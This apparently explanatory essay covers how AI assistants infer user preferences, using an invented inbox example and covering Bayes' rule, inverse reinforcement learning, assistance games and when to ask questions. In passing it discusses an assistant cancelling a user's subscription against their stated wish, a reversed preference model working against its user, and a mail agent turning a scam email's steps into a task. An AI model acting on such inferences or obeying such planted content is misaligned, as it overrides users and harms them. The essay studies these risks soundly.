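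凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, describes OpenAI's guidance that models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend instead of just following instructions to the letter. Models should also help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, which limits how far a model may substitute its own idea of what someone needs.

OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. An unread subscription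 is the kind of case he thinks such examples leave out, because the considerations conflict.

### A user with two sets of preferences

Both companies assume that the user has preferences that can be understood. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when a person's preferences conflict. They begin with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The host can't tell which by watching the guest eat.

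They model the user of an online platform as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead, but it gets to decide whether to leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2;
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead;
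- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has an appetite for more;
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

A visit then has two phases. System 2 benefits from 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, gaining *v* − *W* from each. After that, system 1 may keep the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* because the user gets nothing from them and could be elsewhere. The expected length and benefit of a visit are therefore:

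length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.4, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0. The user looks at five items on average and gains 2 units. The platform could change its content to lengthen the average visit to six items in two ways. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer, with *q* = 5/6, the benefit rises to 2.4. If it is only harder to put down, with *p* = 1/2, the benefit falls to 1. Raising *p* further lengthens visits until *p* reaches 2/3, where the user looks at seven items on average and gains nothing. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, and a platform that measured only engagement would have had no warning.

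The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so better intentions wouldn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that a browser plug-in working for the user would have the same difficulty with only the same data. So would an inbox assistant that moved whatever its user clicks on to the top.

Unlike with the chips, the user consumes less of the unread weekly than they say they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking preferences of system 2 as the person's actual ones, which suggests keeping the subscription, since the user chose it while thinking ahead. But the user also set the budget while thinking ahead. Giving priority to system 2 therefore means not using the morning's distractions as a guide to what the user wants, but it doesn't settle whether to renew.

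They recommend keeping the concept of preferences but using a better model of how preferences produce behaviour, along with small amounts of other data to help distinguish content that users value from content they merely can't stop consuming.

### Preferences formed in the asking

Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets, one offering a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a larger one. Many people chose the likelier win but put a higher price on the riskier bet. If they had been answering from a fixed ranking, their choices and prices should have put the bets in the same order. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and ran their own in 1979, but the effect persisted despite controls meant to make it disappear.

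A question about the weekly could have the same problem. A user might sincerely refuse to pay $120 for a year of it, but just as sincerely choose to drop a different subscription if asked to give one up.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is one reason to stop treating preferences as basic. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where they can, and then decides. The user might judge the weekly by what it teaches them, what it costs and whether its reporters deserve support. An assistant that learned only that the user decided to keep it wouldn't know what to do if the price doubled or the best reporter left.

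Sometimes a person weighs two options and neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, and a small change in price can distinguish it from indifference. If keeping and cancelling a subscription were equally good to a user, taking a dollar off the price would make them prefer to keep it. If the dollar makes no difference, the user hasn't found a common scale for money and reading, and no amount of data about them will reveal which option they prefer.

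Preferences also change. Some change because the user learns something, and an assistant could handle those cases by aiming at what the user would want with better information. But a person may also take up a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the later preferences are then better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that served only current preferences might also shift them. If it hid the weekly because the user never opened it, the user would have fewer occasions to want it.

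### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, by standards that society agrees on for that role. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone prefers. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It gives weight to the values behind a request, and it respects other people as well as its user. With the weekly, it would show the user the reading record, the renewal date and the budget, and let them decide.

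They still allow preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort they would trade for time. Archiving shoe advertisements is surely such a task. Deciding what to do with the weekly is less clearly one, because it partly concerns what kind of reader the user wants to be.

Preferences can be defended in several ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a *reward function*, the numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise, can encode almost any target on Gabriel's list. It could score informed preferences or well-being instead of clicks, though it may not be the best way to represent norms. If so, many of the faults lie in how developers have estimated preferences, not in the mathematics. This defence doesn't help with a preferential gap, because an ordinary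 score always ranks one option above the other or makes them equal.

Another reply is that the alternatives are vaguer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) accepts that values are intuitively appealing because they are what people really care about, but finds Gabriel's definition of them hard to put into practice. "Be a good assistant" is also hard to put into practice. A developer can count how often users reverse an action, but has no comparable measure of how well an assistant respected their values.

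Even a good assistant has to find out what its particular user prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and treat it as separate from learning how to assist. But the two can conflict, because users also have preferences about how to be helped. A user may want an assistant that cancels first and never raises hard choices. If society's standard for assistants forbids this, it overrides the user on a matter that affects hardly anyone else.

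### The charge of paternalism

Acting on informed preferences carries a similar risk. Suppose the assistant cancels the weekly because it infers that the user would have agreed if they had looked at the figures, a preference nobody has observed. Gabriel describes the method as applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences that people actually show, and here the assistant decides what to correct. If it is wrong, the user has lost a subscription they said they wanted, and the assistant can still claim that they wanted it cancelled.

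In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin allowed that, in politics, coercing people for their own good may sometimes be justified. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose, and so to deny that anyone had overruled them. An assistant that cancels against the user's stated wish, to protect their budget, should at least describe this as overruling them.

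An assistant sometimes needs to look past the user's beliefs. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge with no time for a warning. Mill thought a bystander could seize him without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. Similarly, if a user tells the assistant to pay a plainly fraudulent invoice, holding the payment back serves what the user wants. But where the danger is only possible, Mill thought others should warn the man and let him decide, since only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

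The weekly belongs with Mill's second case because the assistant has two weeks before the renewal and the user may consider $120 worth risking. If the assistant supplies the missing information, the user can make the choice, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what the user would want if informed. Askell and Carlsmith similarly ask Claude to care about a user's flourishing without being paternalistic.

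If people form some of their preferences while answering, a warning can't be entirely neutral. An assistant could write to a subscriber, "You haven't opened any of the 50 issues. Shall I cancel before it renews?" or "You have 50 issues waiting. Shall I pick out three to start with?" Both are accurate, but they invite different replies, and the assistant has to choose which to send.

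## Inferring preferences from behaviour and background knowledge

An assistant deciding whether to keep or archive a newsletter often hasn't been told what the user wants. It may still have a receipt, a record of which issues the user opened, and general knowledge about subscribers. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much each piece of evidence should change the assistant's opinion. The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis about the user before the assistant considers any evidence about that particular user.

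### A receipt and ten unopened issues

In the invented inbox, the user wants 4 percent of the bulk messages, so we can assume a 4 percent prior that they want a bulk sender that is new to the assistant. The assistant then finds a receipt for a subscription from that sender, rather than for a single purchase such as a pair of shoes. Suppose it finds subscription receipts for 90 percent of the senders the user wants and for 2 percent of the others, such as a magazine they no longer want but still pay for.

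The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if wanted) ÷ P(evidence if unwanted)

The odds that the user wants the sender start at 0.04 to 0.96, or 1 to 24. The receipt is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45 times as likely if the user wants the sender, so the odds become 45 to 24, a probability of about 65 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since among 1,000 such senders, 36 of the 40 wanted ones and about 19 of the 960 unwanted ones have receipts. Even with evidence this strong, there is about a one in three chance that the sender is unwanted, because unwanted senders are so much more common.

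Now the assistant notices that the user hasn't opened the last ten issues. Suppose this happens with probability 0.2 if they want the newsletter and 0.8 if they don't. The odds that they want it fall by a factor of four, to 45 to 96, which is a probability of about 32 percent.

The user probably no longer wants the newsletter, but the assistant still shouldn't archive it. If a lost issue does 30 units of harm and a leftover advertisement does 1, as assumed earlier, the expected harm is about 9.6 units from archiving the next issue and about 0.7 from leaving it. The probability that the user still wants the newsletter is about 32 percent, ten times the 3.2 percent threshold worked out earlier.

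Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among senders the user wants, a receipt doesn't affect whether the user opens the issues. This may be false, since people might be more likely to open what they have paid for. The result also depends heavily on the invented figures. If the user often forgets to cancel, so that 20 percent of unwanted senders have receipts, the receipt raises the probability only to about 16 percent. To estimate such figures, the assistant needs some account of how a person's wants affect their behaviour.

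### Reasoning back from behaviour to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000) studied a general form of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An ordinary reinforcement learning program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program is instead given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice.

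Inferring a user's preferences can help an assistant more than copying the user's habits, because habits give little guidance about a sender who writes for the first time. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research on Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been among the world's highest for so long that past sales alone can't show what buyers would do if it fell. Researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate what would happen under lower taxes.

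The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A route planner can succeed without discovering anyone's real motives. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), inferred preferences needn't match the true ones when the aim is imitation, but they must match when the aim is to understand what someone wants.

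Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic avoids the zero solution, but Rawat and Rust still list degeneracy among the problems both fields share.

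### How much a choice reveals

Early methods assumed that people act optimally. A common replacement is the *noisily rational* model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form:

P(*c*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*c*′))

Here *r*(*c*) is the value of option *c* to the person, and the sum runs over all the options they had. *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. If reading an issue is worth one unit more than skipping it, a person reads it half the time when *β* = 0, 73 percent of the time when *β* = 1, and 95 percent of the time when *β* = 3. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), AI developers use the same model, usually with a fixed *β*, when they train language models on people's ratings of answers.

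Jeon and his co-authors show that many kinds of behaviour count as choices of this sort. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they disliked what it was about to do. Shoes lined up by a door suggest that the owner wants them there. To use such evidence, a system has to work out which options the person had, and it may get this wrong. An unopened newsletter is evidence that the user doesn't want it only if they saw it and could have opened it. If the assistant had already archived it, the user made no choice about it.

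Random noise averages out over many choices, but people also make systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student plainly didn't want to lose sleep and then miss the deadline. But a noisily rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and meant to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and meant to finish even later.

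Suppose reading an issue is worth one unit more than skipping it to a user who wants the newsletter, and one unit less to a user who doesn't. If *β* = 1 and each issue is a separate choice, the ten unopened issues are about 22,000 times as likely from the second user. The probability that the user wants the newsletter, which was 65 percent after the receipt, would fall to about 1 in 12,000, and the assistant would confidently archive it. The earlier figures of 0.2 and 0.8 gave 32 percent because they allowed for one cause, such as a busy month, behind all ten skips.

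### A stated goal as evidence

A person's stated goal can also be treated as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has tested it only on grass and dirt, and her instructions don't mention lava. A robot that takes them literally may drive straight into lava.

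Their proposal is that the robot should treat her stated goal as an observation about her true one, made with particular surroundings in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to state a goal if following it would produce good results in those surroundings:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* · *V*)

*V* measures how well the robot's behaviour would serve the true goal if it followed the stated goal in the surroundings Alice had in mind. Where there is no lava, a goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. Alice's instruction therefore doesn't favour either goal, and the robot should remain unsure whether she wants it to avoid lava.

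The same reasoning applies if a user says "clear out the marketing mail" while looking at a screen of 20 messages, all advertisements. Archiving all bulk mail and archiving only advertising would have the same effect on that screen, so the instruction is no evidence that the user wants paid newsletters archived. The user's silence about newsletters isn't evidence either, because the user may never have thought about them, just as Wittgenstein's speaker may never have thought about dice. The assistant therefore has to rely on its prior and whatever else it knows.

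In the experiments, a simulated designer wrote goals for maps of dirt and grass, and the robot then crossed maps that were 5 percent lava. The robot sampled possible true goals consistent with the stated one and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the stated goal literally, and it reliably avoided lava in the simplest versions of the experiments. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained without lava, which could mistake lava for the target.

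Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. An inbox assistant with the same caution would leave email from every unfamiliar sender in the inbox, including new advertisers. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions to get the full benefit.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person acts alone while a machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this approach to build an assistant. First, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximize the owner's reward. The harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor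 way to teach the robot to make it. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, *θ*. The human knows *θ*, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Each sees what the other does, and the robot updates its beliefs about *θ* as they play. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach, because learning and teaching increase their shared reward.

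One of their examples shows the incentive. The human values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* = 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

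The two plans are equally good when 92(1 − *θ*) = 51, or *θ* = 41/92. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.446 to 0.554. A robot that assumed she was acting alone would expect her to do this only when *θ* is exactly 0.5. In a further experiment with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, simulated people who chose their movements partly to inform the robot gave it better estimates of those preferences than people who only pursued the highest reward.

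An inbox user may also act to influence the assistant. Someone who knows it tracks what they open might open a newsletter they have no time to read, just to keep receiving it. The same click is better evidence of reading habits if the user doesn't know about the tracking, but the assistant can't always tell whether they do.

Computing good behaviour in these games is difficult. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used about ten possible preferences or fewer, in small grid worlds. Its method handled around 10^400 possible goals in an environment resembling the building game Minecraft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow while the robot is working, and gives an exact solution for cases where a single step can resolve the uncertainty.

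*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated interactions whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit covers the hardest cases, and an inbox may be much easier.

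### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

All these methods assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system could not also learn this from behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

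Their opening theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly the observed actions. The user in the worked example paid for a newsletter and opened none of ten issues. Each row below explains that whole record.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To read the newsletter | Puts off anything long |
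| To be rid of it | Forgets to cancel |
| Nothing in particular | Pays and skips automatically, regardless of what they want |
| To pay and not read | Perfectly |
| The opposite of paying and not reading | Picks the worst option every time |

Most people would consider only the first two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help eliminate the other rows. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

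Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three rows come close to this minimum because they add only a few lines of code to a description of what the person does. The third row, for instance, needs only the list of actions and a reward of zero.

A sensible explanation is longer, they argue, because it has to specify the intricate details of how strong each bias is. For example, people asked to write down digits of their social security number will then offer more or less for goods depending on the digits, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so a sensible explanation contains judgements that aren't in the behaviour.

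Even if that argument is wrong, favouring simple explanations fails in another way. Both parts of any sensible explanation can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and always aims for the worst result by their own standards. The reversed explanation makes the same predictions, and its program is barely longer. An assistant that adopted it would work against its user while believing it was helping.

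These steps aren't equally secure. The opening theorem is certain but, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, trivial. The claims about short programs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one that makes the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are complex. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that an assistant can't use simplicity alone to decide whether to pursue an outcome or avoid it.

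Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Watching an optimal agent in enough different surroundings can remove much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but this problem remains even when the observer knows everything the person would do. Asking the user doesn't strictly solve it either, because an answer is another piece of behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

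### Assumptions that make inference possible

People infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible. The replies to their argument mostly propose particular assumptions of this kind.

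Shah and colleagues tested some assumptions about how people plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person is close to optimal or the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Either addition rules out the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to pursue. In simulated navigation tasks, learning how the person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned this was so much less accurate than an exact planner that the benefit was lost, and they recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

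Known preferences would be particularly useful in an inbox. If the user has told the assistant that they want their bank's monthly summaries, but they leave those unopened as often as everything else, then unopened mail is probably weak evidence of what this user wants. If they are equally likely to leave mail unopened whether or not they want the sender, the ten unopened issues should leave the probability at 65 percent.

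Other researchers have built specific human failings into their models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and short-sightedness together from their movements around a simple map. When a few actions fit several explanations, as they often do, the model keeps the range of explanations that human observers also give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a general principle, that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. This would give more weight to choices made after longer thought, so taking out a subscription would be stronger evidence of what someone wants than skipping an issue over breakfast.

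Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that anyone could apply such a principle in practice. Even a correct model of a bias may not be enough. People often discount the future hyperbolically, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but taking the $100 when day 30 arrives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

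The argument therefore has a narrower consequence for an inbox assistant than the paper's title might suggest. The assistant can still infer preferences from receipts and clicks, but its conclusions rest partly on assumptions that this evidence can't confirm. Some of these are very safe, such as the assumption that hardly anyone pays for a newsletter they expect to dislike. It is much less safe to assume that ten unopened issues mean a lack of interest rather than a bad month, and that uncertainty affects what the assistant should do.

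### Typical people and particular users

Language models learn many of these assumptions from human writing, in which people usually want the things they pay for and complain about advertising. A model can therefore make a reasonable guess about what a new user wants before it has seen any of their mail.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build this knowledge into Bayes' rule. Their system uses a language model to propose several things the user might intend, each written as an ordinary sentence, and to score how well each fits the conversation. It revises the list and the scores as the user says more, so every possible intention doesn't have to be listed in advance. They concede that they may not have a trustworthy prior, and note that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can change with irrelevant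 details such as typos.

The prior that a model gets from text mostly describes typical people, which helps with most users but can mislead the assistant about an unusual one. Suppose a buyer for a chain of shoe shops signs up for competitors' sale announcements to watch their prices, and has paid for none of them. In the worked example, a missing receipt has probability 0.1 if the user wants the sender and 0.98 if not, so it lowers the probability that she wants the announcements from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. This is well below the 3.2 percent threshold, so the assistant archives announcements that she wants, though archiving them would be right for almost anyone else.

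The figure of 0.1 is wrong for her, as is the prior, because it assumes that people pay for the bulk mail they want, which is true only of the original inbox. Her own behaviour could correct the error fairly quickly. If people who want an announcement are four times as likely to open it as people who don't, two opened announcements would raise the probability that she wants them above 6 percent. But she is unlikely to open messages that the assistant has already removed from the inbox.

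General background knowledge can also help if the assistant connects it to the right facts. If a user's email signature says she works as a shoe buyer, a language model can probably work out why she reads shoe advertisements. That inference relies on a prior about typical buyers, which fits her better than a prior about typical people but could still be wrong about which competitors she follows.

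Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful", but would be poor models of people on their own. They recommend placing this knowledge inside a more structured account of how people make decisions.

### Experiments with past behaviour

Researchers have begun to measure how much a user's history improves on general knowledge. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, simulates the iPhone of an invented person, Jordan Avery, with 26 apps. It gives AI agents a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, payments and workouts, and 130 requests that leave out details. Agents can find some of the missing details in the log, such as Jordan's usual restaurant. For others, such as how many people are coming tomorrow, they have to ask Jordan, who is played by a language model.

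The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions but completed only 47.7 percent of the tasks with every detail right. It got 76.3 percent of the details it could have inferred from the log right, while the other agents got between 62.1 and 74.2 percent. Sometimes an agent noticed it had a choice to make but drew the wrong conclusion from the log, and sometimes it didn't notice the choice at all.

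The researchers also varied how much of the log an agent could see. Without any of it, Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, got 35 percent of the inferable details right. With the 50 events most relevant to the request, it got 63 percent, and seeing the full log did not improve that score. The 35 percent roughly indicates how well an agent does without being told about the person, but it may overstate what general knowledge contributes, because the agent could still find some of Jordan's data in the apps.

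In 11 tasks, Jordan's request contradicted an old habit, such as when Jordan asked for a premium car after usually choosing the cheapest. In another ten, Jordan's recent behaviour had changed, such as when Jordan began choosing aisle seats after mostly choosing window seats. The agents personalised both groups of tasks less accurately than the average task, though they were no worse at carrying out the actions.

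Real histories are probably harder to use than Jordan's. Whenever the log gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, the designers changed it until the preference was clear. They also tested only one invented person, so the results don't show how well agents would do with other kinds of users.

A user's history helped much less in a test of shopping assistants. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models, which did well when they had a shopper's full preferences at the start. All five did worse when they had to discover those preferences through conversation, and adding the shopper's past ratings made little difference. The shoppers had to work out some of their preferences during the conversation, so their ratings may not have contained the information the models needed, whereas Jordan's log was designed to contain it.

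The benefit of using a user's history also depends on the model. *ComPASS* (2026), a study of AI companions that offer emotional support, compared answers to each user's last three requests with and without the earlier history. Large models matched the user's preferences better with the history, but general-purpose small models did worse. A small model trained on long synthetic histories improved, which suggests that size isn't the only obstacle.

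Some preferences should carry over to kinds of choices that don't appear in the user's record. Someone who always books cheap flights may also want a cheap hotel. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tests this sort of transfer in 29.3 percent of its benchmark cases. Its method keeps a single hypothesis about the user's preference and revises it only after checking the revision against the accumulated history.

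Keeping only the most likely hypothesis is easier than storing and applying a set of probabilities, but it can lose information that matters. If the assistant in the worked example kept only its best guess after ten unopened issues, it would record that the user doesn't want the newsletter and archive it, ignoring the 32 percent chance that the guess was wrong, which was the reason to leave the newsletter alone. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, still describes inferring unstated preferences from past activity as an open challenge.

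### Evidence that nobody wrote down

An assistant can only take into account what has been recorded. In *The Agent Never Had My Judgment*, Jim Christian describes a scam email that his mail agent encountered in 2026. A stranger asked whether his exercise bike was still for sale. Christian had never owned one, lived in Spain, and had never used Kijiji, the Canadian classifieds site supposedly involved. He recognised the scam within two seconds.

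He replied "Yes £500" to see what would happen. Thirteen minutes later he received a fake Kijiji notice saying that the bike had sold for 500 Canadian dollars. Its link led to a chat window where a supposed support agent asked for his card details. He typed some nonsense, closed the window and forgot about it. Four days after the first email, his own agent's morning summary listed shipping the bike as a high-priority task, on the grounds that the buyer had paid. The next morning's summary listed the task again, with steps copied almost word for word from the scammer's notice.

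Christian didn't need to mark the messages as a scam to dismiss them, so the mailbox looked much as it would have if he had meant to deal with the sale later. The only thing he wrote was "Yes £500". Someone selling a bike is much more likely to send that reply than someone who has never owned one, so a system that applied Bayes' rule to the mailbox alone would have treated it as evidence for the sale.

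He blames the missing background knowledge and quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." He could write a rule telling the agent to ignore Canadian classifieds, but that rule wouldn't stop the next scam, and he can't list everything he doesn't own or do. When he published the account, he had deleted the task but hadn't written a rule.

The mailbox was somewhat more informative than Christian's account suggests. The price had changed currency, the link didn't lead to Kijiji's own site, and someone who had never used Kijiji would have had no earlier message from it confirming a listing. A security tool he was building classified the link as phishing, with medium confidence. An agent with a suitable prior about unexpected buyers might have caught the scam from these clues without knowing anything about Christian.

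Other silent judgements leave no such clues. One user may glance at a genuine invitation, decide not to go and never reply, while another decides to go but puts off answering until the weekend. For several days their mailboxes contain the same evidence, so the assistant has only its prior for guessing who plans to go.

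## When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can't tell whether its user plans to accept an invitation can ask. But every question takes up some of the attention the user hoped to save by delegating, so the assistant needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

In the 1960s, decision theorists developed a general method, mostly with businesses in mind, for deciding whether to act at once or pay to find out more first. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) analyses such choices, including whether a clinic should adopt a new drug. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) states the theory briefly and in general form. It is reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984).

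The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. For an AI agent considering a question *q*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it in roughly this form:

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) · *V*(beliefs after answer *y*) − *V*(beliefs now)

*V* is the expected result of the best action the agent could take with those beliefs, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent should ask the question when VoI(*q*) is greater than the burden the question puts on the user. If the agent would take the same action after every answer, the two terms are equal and VoI(*q*) is zero.

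### One issue or a year of issues

The assistant found a receipt for the newsletter and ten unopened issues, which together imply a chance of about 32 percent that the user still wants it. The expected loss is about 9.6 units for archiving the next issue and about 0.7 for keeping it, so the assistant keeps it.

Suppose a question burdens the user by 2 units, as much as two leftover advertisements. If the user says they want the newsletter, the assistant keeps the issue, as it would have done anyway. If they say they don't, which is 68 percent likely, the assistant archives the issue and saves them 1 unit. The answer therefore saves the user about 0.7 units on average, so asking would leave them about 1.3 units worse off.

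The assistant could have ruled out this question without considering any answers. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that even perfect information is worth no more than the expected loss from taking the best available action now, which is 0.7 here.

But the answer also applies to later issues. If the newsletter is weekly and the assistant remembers the answer, the answer saves about 52 × 0.68, or 35 units, over a year. The question is worth asking if at least three issues remain. If the assistant forgot the answer and asked again every week, it would take 104 units from the user to save them 35.

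Waiting for more evidence is a poor substitute for asking in this example. Suppose each further run of ten unopened issues shifts the odds as much as the first did. After two more runs, the probability that the user wants the newsletter would fall to about 2.8 percent, just under the threshold for archiving, and the assistant would archive the remaining 32 issues. But the user would already have received 20 issues they probably didn't want, and the assistant might still be wrong to archive the rest. Waiting would reduce the expected loss for the year only from about 35 units to about 34.

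### When a mistake is easy to undo

These figures assume that losing a paid issue does 30 units of harm. If the user can easily find a wrongly archived issue, perhaps because each evening the assistant lists everything it has archived, the mistake may do only 3 units of harm.

The earlier archiving threshold used the figure of 30. For any harm *L*, archiving is better when *pL* < 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the user wants the message, or:

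*p* < 1/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 30 this is 1/31, as before, and with *L* = 3 it is 1/4. An assistant should keep a message with a 10 percent chance of being wanted if the user may never find it again, but archive it if they can easily get it back. The newsletter has a 32 percent chance of being wanted, so it stays in the inbox either way.

A question about a single issue is never worth 2 units in this example, whatever the probability. A perfect answer saves the smaller of 30*p* and 1 − *p*, which is at most 30/31. If the assistant deleted messages permanently and *L* rose to 300, the maximum would still be only 300/301. Raising *L* makes the assistant archive less often but gives it hardly any more reason to ask, because leaving the message alone never loses more than 1 unit.

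Questions are worth more when every available action could be costly. Suppose a $500 invoice is due today and the assistant is 95 percent sure that it is genuine. Paying a fake invoice would lose $500, and failing to pay a genuine one would incur a $50 late fee. The expected loss is $25 if the assistant pays and $47.50 if it doesn't, so it should pay if it doesn't ask. If the user would recognise a fake, asking saves $25 on average, even though the assistant is much surer about the invoice than about the newsletter.

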